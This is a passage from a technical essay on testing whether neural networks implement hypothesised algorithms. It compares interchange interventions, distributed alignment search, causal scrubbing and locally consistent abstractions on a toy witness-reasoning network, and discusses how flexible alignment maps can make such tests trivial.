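Consider a small network for the witness task. Its first layer computes $j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w + r - 1)$, which is 1 only when $w$ and $r$ both are, and passes $f$ along unchanged. Its second layer has two neurons that mix these values,

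$$a_1 = 0.8j - 0.6f, \qquad a_2 = 0.6j + 0.8f,$$

and the network outputs "yes" if $0.2a_1 + 1.4a_2$ exceeds 0.5. That sum equals $j + f$, so the network gets all eight inputs right.

Suppose the experimenter looks for $J$ in the second layer and tries the pair of inputs that both get "yes". The base $(1, 1, 0)$ gives activations $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the source $(0, 1, 1)$ gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Swapping $a_1$ makes the sum of squares 0.72, swapping $a_2$ makes it 1.28, and swapping both makes it 1. The output stays "yes" after all three swaps, though it should have become "no". Over all 64 pairs, swapping $a_1$ gives the right output for 52 but never changes the network's answer, and swapping $a_2$ or the whole layer gives the right output for 40.

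The network still computes $J$, but the swaps fail because neither neuron encodes it alone. Stanford AI Lab treats perfect task accuracy with imperfect IIA as a sign that the network's solution is unsystematic by the standard of the high-level model. Another possible explanation is that the experimenter intervened on the wrong part of the network.

### Learning which directions to swap

$J$ lies along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, since $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 = j$. The perpendicular direction gives $-0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 = f$. The experimenter can rotate the layer's activations into these coordinates, replace the first coordinate with the source's value, leave the second alone and rotate back. For the pair above, the base is $(1, 0)$ in the new coordinates and the source is $(0, 1)$. Copying the first coordinate gives $(0, 0)$, which rotates back to $(0, 0)$, and the output is "no", as the hypothesis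 requires. All 64 swaps succeed in the rotated coordinates.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns it by gradient descent. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at the site on the base and source inputs, and let the columns of $U$ be the $k$ perpendicular directions, each of length one, that DAS has picked out for $J$. The swap is

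$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + UU^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

which takes the part of the activation along those directions from the source and everything else from the base. For each training pair, the high-level model supplies the answer that the network ought to give after the swap. DAS adjusts the rotation to make that answer more probable, by minimising

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{h \leftarrow h_{b \leftarrow s}}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{J \leftarrow s}(b)\Big),$$

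where $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the right answer. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, so the training cannot teach the network a new algorithm. It can still find directions that steer the output in ways the network never normally uses, and with an unrestricted map in place of a rotation this danger becomes much worse.

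In the pair-matching result described earlier, which comes from the same paper, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in a layer of 16 neurons, while the best result from a search through groups of neurons was 60%. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs, so they show that a matching rotation exists but are weaker evidence of how it does on new pairs. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, use separate pairs for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final score, which is better practice. DAS needs a separate training run at every candidate site, so to save time they first compare the effects of many quick swaps with the effects that the high-level model predicts, and run DAS only where the two look alike. On multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, this came close to the accuracy of a full search in about a twentieth of the time.

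### What the swapped part contains

A site can get a perfect score on $J$ even if it contains only the variables from which $J$ is computed. Suppose a network stores $W$ and $R$ separately at the site and combines them in a later layer. Copying both from the source has the same effect on the output as copying $J$, so all 64 swaps succeed. The hypothesis is still true of this network, because the network does combine the report with the witness's reliability before answering, but an experimenter who concluded that the site contains $J$ would be wrong about where that happens.

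She can find out by trying to swap $W$ alone. In the base, a reliable witness reports nothing, $(0, 1, 0)$. In the source, an unreliable witness reports seeing the suspect, $(1, 0, 0)$. $J$ is 0 in both. If the site stores $W$ separately, copying it gives the base a report from a reliable witness, and the output becomes "yes". If the site stores only $J$, its contents are the same in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing.

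The DAS paper reports a test of this kind, in which Geiger and Wu's team trained a second rotation inside the directions that DAS had found. In the pair-matching network, they looked for the identity of the first object inside the variable that records whether the left-hand pair matches. The IIA was about 50%, which is chance, so the network seems to represent the match itself and not the two objects. They also tested BERT, an earlier language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. DAS had found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the second rotation could pick out the identity of a single word within it with an IIA of 97% or 98%, so the directions DAS had found mostly encoded which words were present rather than whether one entailed the other.

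Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, on a task with the same logical form as the witness example. The network had to output the truth value of $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ represents whether two input tokens are the same or different. It was trained only on inputs and correct outputs, so it could have learned $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$ instead. It reached 99.7% accuracy. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect site for $o_1 \wedge o_2$ in layer 7 and concluded that the network uses the first formula, which is reasonable because the second never computes $o_1 \wedge o_2$. They also found $o_1$ alone in layer 5, which suggests that the network combines it with $o_2$ between those layers.

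### From sentence pairs to Alpaca

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, which predates DAS: write a causal model, search for an alignment between it and the network, and verify the alignment with interchange interventions. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), copying the intermediate sum from the source to the base should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

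Their experiment used pairs of sentences with quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They based their high-level model on an existing logic for such sentences, which works out the answer phrase by phrase. BERT got 88% of the hardest test examples right, and swaps showed that it partly followed this phrase-by-phrase structure. An older kind of network got 46% right and showed no sign of following the structure.

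Two years later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns how many directions to swap as well as which ones. They asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, and compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- The price is above the lower bound (one variable), and the last step checks the upper bound.
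- The price is above the lower bound and below the upper bound (two variables).
- The price is no further from the middle of the range than half the range's width.
- The last step receives the whole range as a single variable and checks the price against it.

Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Both models that check the bounds separately reached an IIA of at least 85%, while the other two peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. So the swaps separated hypotheses that behaviour alone could not. They did not identify a single best model, but the two successful models are compatible, because the first is the second with one variable left out. This also shows that a high-level model can do well on this test and still be incomplete.

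### What a causal abstraction is

IIA is a measurement, and it needs a definition of the relation that it is supposed to measure. The version of *Causal Abstraction* that Geiger and colleagues published in 2025 gives the most general one. It starts with two maps. The map $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and the map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. $\mathcal{H}$ is an *exact transformation* of $\mathcal{L}$ under $(\tau, \omega)$ if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

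$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big).$$

If we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state, we must get the same state as when we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. The maps we use to translate must also cover every state of the high-level model and every intervention on it that is under consideration. Finally, if one intervention on the network extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation.

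This leaves $\tau$ free to scramble the network's variables together in any way that makes the equation true. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter. It requires an alignment $\langle \Pi, \pi \rangle$, in which $\Pi$ sorts the network's variables into separate cells, with one cell $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$. A leftover cell $\Pi_\bot$ holds the unmapped components, the parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. For each $X$, a function $\pi_X$ converts the values in its cell into a value of $X$. Putting these functions together gives

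$$\tau_\pi(v) = \bigcup_{X} \pi_X\big(\mathrm{Proj}_{\Pi_X}(v)\big),$$

and in the same way a map $\omega_\pi$ for interventions that set whole cells. $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ under the alignment if it is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ under $(\tau_\pi, \omega_\pi)$. This is the relation that "causal abstraction" usually refers to in work on neural networks.

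Geiger and his co-authors prove that any such alignment amounts to three successive simplifications. We first ignore some variables, then treat groups of the rest as single variables, and then treat some of the resulting variables' values as the same. For example, if a network stores $W$ and $R$ side by side, we would ignore everything else at the site, treat the two as one variable, and give the value 0 to every combination except a report from a reliable witness.

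The definition sorts variables into non-overlapping cells, but both neurons in the small witness network carry a mixture of $J$ and $F$. We therefore describe the network in rotated coordinates before sorting. The rotation is reversible, so it preserves the network's causal structure. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues call this combination of translation and abstraction "abstraction-under-translation". The claim after a successful run of DAS is that the high-level model abstracts the rotated network.

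In practice, experimenters derive $\pi_J$ from the known translation of inputs and outputs rather than writing it by hand. They run the network on an input, look at the activations aligned with $J$, and assign them the value that $J$ has on that input. Activations that no input produces get no value. The swaps therefore test only states that the network can produce at the site, although the resulting combinations with the rest of the base run may be new. Because of this limit, Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat abstraction based on interchange interventions as a separate notion, weaker than constructive abstraction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which uses DAS on the language model Llama, narrows the claim further by defining causal abstraction relative to a particular dataset of input pairs.

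### Why a perfect score is not enough

The equation for exact transformation compares every variable in the high-level model, whereas IIA compares only the output. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA therefore depends on the high-level model only through the answers it supplies. Their method replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it finds variables about as well as DAS-style training on the same amount of data. For the witness example, the rule would be to answer "yes" if the source has good testimony or the base has footage. An experimenter using this rule would get exactly the same IIA as one using the full model of $J$ and $Y$.

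So a high-level model can contain steps that the network lacks, if they never affect the output. Suppose we add a variable $C = W \wedge F$ to the witness model, which records whether the witness and the camera agree that the suspect was there, and align it with a neuron that is 0 on every input. The answer is still $J \vee F$, so $C$ is an idle step. Swapping the neuron changes nothing in the network, and swapping $C$ doesn't change the model's answer, so all 64 swaps on $C$ succeed. All 64 swaps on $J$ succeed too, so the enlarged model scores 100%. But the neuron doesn't record whether the witness and the camera agree, because it is always 0 and $C$ is sometimes 1. The equation for exact transformation therefore fails at $C$, even though the output matches after every swap.

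In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove that a high-level model with one intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network if every possible swap succeeds. They take for granted that the same activations never occur with two different values of that variable. *Causal Abstraction* later states this condition explicitly and notes that the abstraction does not hold without it. The small witness network meets the condition because its activation along the direction for $J$ always equals $J$. All 64 swaps also succeed, so the original witness model is a causal abstraction of the network.

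Experimenters can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a large network, so Chang and colleagues say that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not establish a constructive abstraction. They also note that DAS produces a procedure for swapping, not a function from activations to values of $J$. To check the intermediate steps directly, experimenters would have to supply such a function for each variable and compare its value with the high-level model's after every swap. Causal scrubbing does not check these steps either, since it measures only the output.

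An easy precaution is to delete any variable whose swaps never change the high-level model's answer. That would remove $C$, but it could also remove the state that registers support, which the purest doxastic accounts require even if it has no effect. An experimenter could add a variable $T$ to the witness model, recording that the testimony supports the answer, but give it no effect on the answer. $T$ would then pass every swap, even in a network without such a state. On Ye's theory, $T$ does affect the answer, so turning it off should stop good testimony from producing a "yes" when there is no footage. A network without such a state could fail that test.

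## Running causal scrubbing, and where the two tests disagree

During an interchange intervention on $J$, anything else that the answer depends on keeps its value from the base input, so the experimenter may miss a cause she never listed. Causal scrubbing instead replaces every activation that, according to the hypothesis, could change without affecting the answer, and then measures how much worse the network does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022.

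### Replacing whatever the hypothesis allows

The hypothesis, again a high-level model with an alignment map, permits two kinds of replacement. A component mapped to a variable may take its activation from any other input on which that variable has the same value. For example, if a component is supposed to detect whether a number is even, its activation on one even number can be replaced with its activation on any other, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. An unmapped component may take its activation from any input. Redwood uses activations from real inputs because they keep everything typical of the component except its connection with the current input.

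Scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. To do so, it unfolds the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If the camera footage feeds two neurons, the tree contains the footage twice, and the suspect can appear in one copy but not the other. The algorithm starts at the output and works back, sampling a new input at each node.

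In the small witness network, $w$ and $r$ reach the answer through $j$, while $f$ goes there separately, so the tree has three paths. (Redwood allows any rewriting of the network that preserves its outputs, so we can treat everything after $j$ and $f$ as one step.) One run goes like this:

1. Draw a reference input $(W, R, F)$, say (1, 0, 0), in which an unreliable witness reports seeing the suspect and there is no footage. The correct answer is "no", and $J$ and $F$ are both 0.
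2. For $j$, draw an input with $J = 0$, say (0, 1, 1). For $f$, draw one with $F = 0$, say (1, 1, 0).
3. Go back from $j$ to what feeds it. Draw an input that agrees with (0, 1, 1) about $W$, say (0, 0, 0), and another that agrees with it about $R$, say (1, 1, 1).
4. Run the network with $w = 0$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, each from a different input. The output is "no".

The network has now received a reliable witness who reports nothing instead of an unreliable witness who reports a sighting, and its answer is still correct. The answer stays correct on every run because the hypothesis is true of this network.

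Redwood summarises many runs as the share of *loss recovered*. Loss is a measure of how bad the network's answers are, and

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A hypothesis that accounts for everything scores 100%.

Suppose the experimenter wrongly thinks that the network ignores reliability, so that $J$ is $W$. Scrubbing then draws $r$ at random. This matters only for the two inputs in eight that have a report and no footage, where the scrubbed network gives the wrong answer half the time. If we use the error rate as the loss, the scrubbed network's loss is 12.5%, compared with 46.9% for shuffled answers and zero for the original. The loss recovered is 73%, which is too generous for a hypothesis that leaves out whether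 the witness is reliable.

### Parentheses and repeated names

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that it relies on three attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer). In their hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. This hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss. When Redwood added claims about where the heads get their information, the figure fell to 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, and testing the final one involved mixing up to 51 inputs in a single run.

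The percentages make these results look better than they are. They are measured against the loss from shuffling the correct answers, which was as high as 4.30 because the network was extremely confident. At 72% recovered, the loss was still 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance would have had a lower loss, 0.57. A hypothesis can also score well and still be incomplete. An earlier version left out the check on the first parenthesis and recovered 88%.

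The other study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, looked at how a language model continues a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose the text has mentioned Mr Mansour, whose name is split into the tokens "Man" and "sour". When "Man" comes up again, the model should predict "sour". On the usual account, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. An *induction head* in the second layer then finds the token that followed "Man" last time and copies it.

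The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. On text where induction tends to help, its loss was 0.160, and this rose to 0.213 when the researchers fed activations from unrelated text into its induction heads. They measured what share of this gap each hypothesis recovered.

The usual account recovered 35%. Scrubbing each of its three main claims separately had recovered 90%, 79% and 51%, so the errors added up. The researchers then let the heads also use the last three tokens and the average behaviour of the first layer, which raised the figure to 76%. Exempting several first-layer heads from scrubbing raised it to 91%, but that hypothesis explains less of how the model works. A simplified description of most of those heads gave 86%, and special treatment for certain words and punctuation marks raised this to 89%.

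This is decent evidence that the textbook account of induction was too simple, at least for this model, but weaker evidence for its replacement. The hypotheses specified which paths matter but not what the activations on those paths represent, so even a perfect score would not have shown what rule the model follows.

### What became of the method

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop scrubbing, wrote a few months later in a comment on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. In a later review he called the metric the most reasonable one available, but said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which had led Redwood to abandon interpretability. He also described as mediocre the results of one further test, on how the language model GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. Alexandre Variengien, who ran it, scrubbed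 the attention heads outside a proposed circuit using sentences with the same template but different names. He did not scrub the MLPs along the circuit's paths, so the test was fairly lenient.

The amount of computation was another obstacle. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that the number of paths in the tree can grow exponentially, which makes scrubbing impractical for complicated hypotheses. The paper's own method uses the scrubbing criterion for a simpler task. It goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose removal does little harm, without testing what information the connection carries.

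According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, which freezes a component at its average activation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) still used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, testing the circuits they found by freezing everything else at its average. Redwood objects that the average may be a value the network never produces, and that freezing a component removes variation the network may depend on. Barez and colleagues list scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate causal claims about a network.

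### What scrubbing lets through

An experimenter can always get a perfect score by claiming that everything matters. Suppose she hypothesizes that every part of the witness network stores all three facts about the case. Scrubbing can then replace an activation only with one from an input that agrees on all three facts, and the only such input is the original. Nothing changes, so the loss recovered is 100%, but she learns nothing about the network. Milder versions of this are harder to spot. Adding a variable to a hypothesis usually reduces the number of replacements allowed, so listing variables that the network doesn't use does little to lower the score. The induction study's jump to 91% came from exempting heads in this way.

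Averaging causes a different problem, which *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) illustrates with a network that adds up a list of numbers and always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it with a random draw. Half the time the number doesn't change, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes a −1, which brings the total down to the correct answer. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes a 1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

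This can happen only if the network already makes mistakes, because otherwise scrubbing has nothing to improve. Checking inputs one at a time would also expose it. An average may be enough to explain why a network does well overall, but finding out whether it gave a particular answer because of the evidence requires examining that answer. In the discussion of the same post, Shlegeris suggests letting an opponent choose the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. This would probably deal with the adding network, but it would not help against the claim that everything matters, since the opponent would have nothing to choose from.

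Scrubbing also never makes a replacement that *should* change the answer. When a reader asked about adding such replacements, Redwood Research replied that they might be a good idea but could push the network into states it never normally reaches, so a true hypothesis might fail. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies to scrubbing. The run above combined a report, a witness and footage from three different inputs, and in a large network such mixtures can be very unlike anything in training.

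### One network for each test to miss

Suppose a network computes $j$ correctly, but its answer depends only on the footage. It gets seven of the eight inputs right, failing only when a reliable witness saw the suspect and the camera did not. The experimenter tests her original hypothesis, $Y = J \vee F$. Scrubbing draws $j$ from inputs with the same $J$ and $f$ from inputs with the same $F$. The footage value never changes, so the answer stays the same and the loss recovered is 100%.

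An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. With (1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 1) as the source, both of which the network gets right, copying $J = 1$ into the base should change the answer to "yes", but the network still outputs "no". Eight of the 64 swaps fail this way. Like Lehrer's lawyer on the reading where his argument contributes nothing, the network computes what the testimony establishes but would give the same answer if it hadn't.

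Suppose a fourth fact, $T$, is 1 if the transcript uses official language. In the experimenter's data, this happens exactly when a reliable witness reports seeing the suspect. A second network sets $j = t$, does not use the witness or the report, and outputs "yes" if $j$ or $f$ is 1. Copying $j$ from any source gives the right value of $J$, so all 64 interchange interventions succeed. Swaps on $F$ also succeed.

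Scrubbing rejects the hypothesis this time. If $J$ really comes from $W$ and $R$, then $T$ is irrelevant, so the algorithm draws $t$ at random. The network is then wrong in three runs out of 16, and the loss recovered is 60%. If the hypothesis had not specified where $J$ comes from, the network would have passed, because scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always go together in the data. Redwood Research admits this limitation. Finding the fault also required the official language to be in a part of the input that scrubbing could replace separately.

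The two tests provide different evidence about whether a network's reasoning is deviant. Interchange interventions test whether changing the evidence variable changes the answer as sound reasoning would, which is what McCain's and Wedgwood's accounts require. They provide little evidence about how the network computed that variable. Causal scrubbing tests whether anything besides the stated evidence affects the answer, so it can reveal a cause that nobody listed. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, while an ordinary interchange intervention changes only the part under test. But a scrubbing score can be high even when the stated evidence has no effect on the answer.

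A third method, *locally consistent abstractions*, checks each step separately. Researchers specify or train a map $\tau$ from activations to the values of the high-level variables, with the map for the output fixed in advance. For every variable $X$ they then require

$$f_X \circ \tau = \tau \circ f_{\Pi_X},$$

where $f_X$ is the high-level mechanism for $X$ and $f_{\Pi_X}$ is the computation in the corresponding part of the network. Translating the activations that feed into a step and applying the high-level mechanism must give the same value as running the network's own step and translating the result. This catches invented steps, such as the idle variable $C$ that both other tests let through, since no map can recover $C$ from a neuron that is always 0. However, local checks can miss a duplicate. If a network computes $J$ twice and averages the copies, a hypothesis that mentions one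 copy will often pass, because on ordinary inputs the copies always agree.

| Fault | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network computes $J$ but never uses it | Reject | Accepts | Reject |
| The network gets $J$ from official language | Accept | Rejects | Accept, on ordinary inputs |
| The high-level model contains the idle step $C$ | Accept | Accepts | Reject |
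| The hypothesis omits a second copy of $J$ | Reject | Rejects | Often accept |

None of the three tests can show how the network carries out a single step of the hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a node that "sorts the list", where the test cannot show which sorting method the network uses. The step from $J$ to the answer has the same problem. Testimony might lead to "yes" through something like Miss Not's upset, and if that route always produced the same answer as sound reasoning, the network would pass all three tests until the experimenter divided the step into smaller ones.

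## Choosing an alignment map strict enough to mean something

Interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and local checks all compare a network with a high-level model through an alignment map, and the experimenter has to decide which maps to allow. In the witness network, a rotation revealed $J$ where swapping neurons had failed. A more flexible map might reveal variables that no rotation can. But it might also do the reasoning itself, and a perfect score would then reflect the map's computation rather than the network's.

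### How far a map may bend

An alignment map $\phi$ describes the activations at a site in new coordinates, and the experimenter assigns some of these to $J$. For any invertible map, the swap is

$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_J(h_s),\ \phi_\bot(h_b)\big),$$

where $\phi_J$ gives the coordinates for $J$ and $\phi_\bot$ gives all the others. The swap works as it does in DAS, except that $\phi$ need not be a rotation.

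If $\phi$ leaves the activations unchanged, she swaps whole neurons. A rotation lets her swap any set of perpendicular directions, and other invertible linear maps also allow directions that are not perpendicular. A non-linear map can bend the space, so the activations with $J = 1$ may lie along a curve or in scattered patches. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversible neural network as the map because it can also convert the new coordinates back into activations.

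There are some reasons to allow maps more flexible than rotations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using an activation's direction to encode each symbol and its order of magnitude to encode the position, so no direction belongs to a single position. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. However, Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation. More flexible maps also carry a risk, even when they are linear. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features.

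### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow every invertible map, the test can hardly fail. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Some map will make every swap succeed, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. The network never gives two different inputs the same activations at any layer.
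3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild conditions for a language model. The team proves that transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly any token in practice.

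The witness task illustrates the proof. Suppose a network solves it and carries all three facts through every layer. We can number the eight inputs from 1 to 8 and choose a $\phi$ that gives the activations for input $n$ the value $n$ in every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, so we can look up the value of whatever variable we assign to that coordinate.

After a swap, the variable's coordinate contains the source's number and the other coordinates contain the base's. If the source's and base's numbers differ, no input produces this mixture, so we can choose $\phi^{-1}$ to map it to activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Activations very close to each other lead to the same answer, so each answer has uncountably many activations. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can have its own activations and $\phi$ can remain one-to-one.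 For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to store earlier variables.

Call the rival algorithm's two variables $P = W \vee F$ and $Q = R \vee F$. Under the map just described, all swaps on $P$ succeed even if the network never computes $P$. The map identifies the two inputs, and we have built the correct combination of $P$ and $Q$ into $\phi^{-1}$. The network only turns the resulting activations into an answer.

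The second condition is essential. The small witness network violates it because its hidden layers keep only $j$ and $f$. Their activations are the same for a report from an unreliable witness, $(1, 0, 0)$, as for no report at all, $(0, 0, 0)$, but $P$ is 1 on one of these inputs and 0 on the other. If the base is $(0, 1, 0)$, copying $P$ from one input should produce "yes" and copying it from the other should produce "no". No map of the hidden layers can achieve this, because the copied values are identical. A network that discards facts after using them is therefore harder to misdescribe. Transformers tend to keep such facts, because each layer adds to the residual stream.

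### Flexible maps in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues looked for such maps in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the pair-matching task. When they used rotations as maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. When they used a ten-layer reversible network instead, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer and no longer suggested this difference.

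They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80% on new swaps. Most of that score must come from the maps, which had trained on up to 1.28 million swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and found non-linear maps with perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size.

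The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Rotation scores followed the model's own accuracy much more closely. The researchers share the intuition that rotations therefore reveal what the model really does, but admit that they cannot justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

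A further experiment bears most directly on deviant reasoning, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each record whether a pair of objects matches. The network had to compute

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C),$$

which equals $B \wedge (A \vee C)$. The researchers used swaps during training to make the network compute $A \wedge B$ and $B \wedge C$ separately in its second layer. Tested there with rotations, this algorithm had perfect IIA, while the rival that computes $A \vee C$ had about 75%. When they trained a network on the rival instead, the rival scored perfectly and the original algorithm had about 65%. Half the swaps should have changed the answer, so a swap that did nothing would have scored 50%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

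The search failed for one correct algorithm for the pair-matching task, which copies the first object and does everything else in the last step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible network was too small. Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on how hard such maps are to find is fair for this algorithm, but for others the search succeeded even in untrained networks.

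Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. An experimenter who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but if she allows any map, passing the test means nothing. They know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers never settled a similar argument about how complex to make *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations.

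### Rocks and circuits

Philosophers of computation met this problem decades ago. Suppose we say that a system runs a program whenever we can match its successive physical states with the program's. A rock warming in the sun would then be running every program, because we can label its successive states with the steps of any program. Geiger and colleagues report that Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used *triviality arguments* of this kind against simple theories of computation.

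David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the states of a computation have components. To implement the computation, a system needs a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. Labelling the rock's states after the fact does not give it such parts. Constructive abstraction has the same requirement, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact transformation alone does not specify where in the network each variable is.

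But Chalmers's reply doesn't work against Sutter's theorem, because $\phi$ can redefine what counts as a part. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument, though Sutter's team does not present it as one. We could insist that the parts be neurons, but then the trained pair-matching network would not count as implementing its algorithm either, since researchers had to rotate its activations to find the variables.

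On Geiger and colleagues' own account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of it, relative to some class $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed translations. They illustrate how much depends on $\mathcal{C}$ with two circuits for the pair-matching task. The original algorithm, $\mathcal{M}$, computes whether each pair matches ($B_1$ and $B_2$) and then compares the results. The other circuit, $\mathcal{M}^*$, computes

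$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2,$$

where a bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $D_2$ is already the final answer, and $D_1$ has no effect on anything. Yet we can translate $\mathcal{M}^*$ into $\mathcal{M}$ by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$.

For the input (0, 1, 1, 1), only the right-hand pair matches, and $D_1$, $D_2$ and $C$ are all 0. Setting $D_1$ to 1 leaves the answer at 0. But in the translated coordinates, $B_1$ is 0 and $B_2$ is 1. If we set $B_1$ to 1 and convert back, both $D_1$ and $D_2$ become 1, so the answer flips, just as it does in $\mathcal{M}$. In the circuit itself, we have fixed $D_1$ at 1 and made $D_2$ depend only on the right-hand pair.

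No linear map could do this. In one case, the base has $(D_1, D_2) = (0, 0)$ and the source has $(1, 0)$. In a second case, the base has $(0, 1)$ and the source has $(1, 1)$. The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so a linear swap adds the same amount to $D_2$. But copying $B_1$ should raise $D_2$ from 0 to 1 in the first case and lower it from 1 to 0 in the second. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out this translation but still permits the rotation that the trained network needed.

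Geiger and colleagues still accept that $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements $\mathcal{M}$ if the translation is allowed. The translation gives an experimenter full control over the circuit in terms of $B_1$ and $B_2$, and they think a minimal notion of implementation should require no more. In their view, $\mathcal{M}^*$ seems to do something different because of what we expect from a good *explanation*, which they treat as a separate matter.

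This is a reasonable use of the word "implement", but it creates a problem for anyone interested in basing. $\mathcal{M}^*$ does not use the variable that records whether the left-hand pair matches. If a system can implement an algorithm without using its own record of the evidence, implementing a sound algorithm cannot be enough for non-deviant reasoning.

### Judging a map by its predictions

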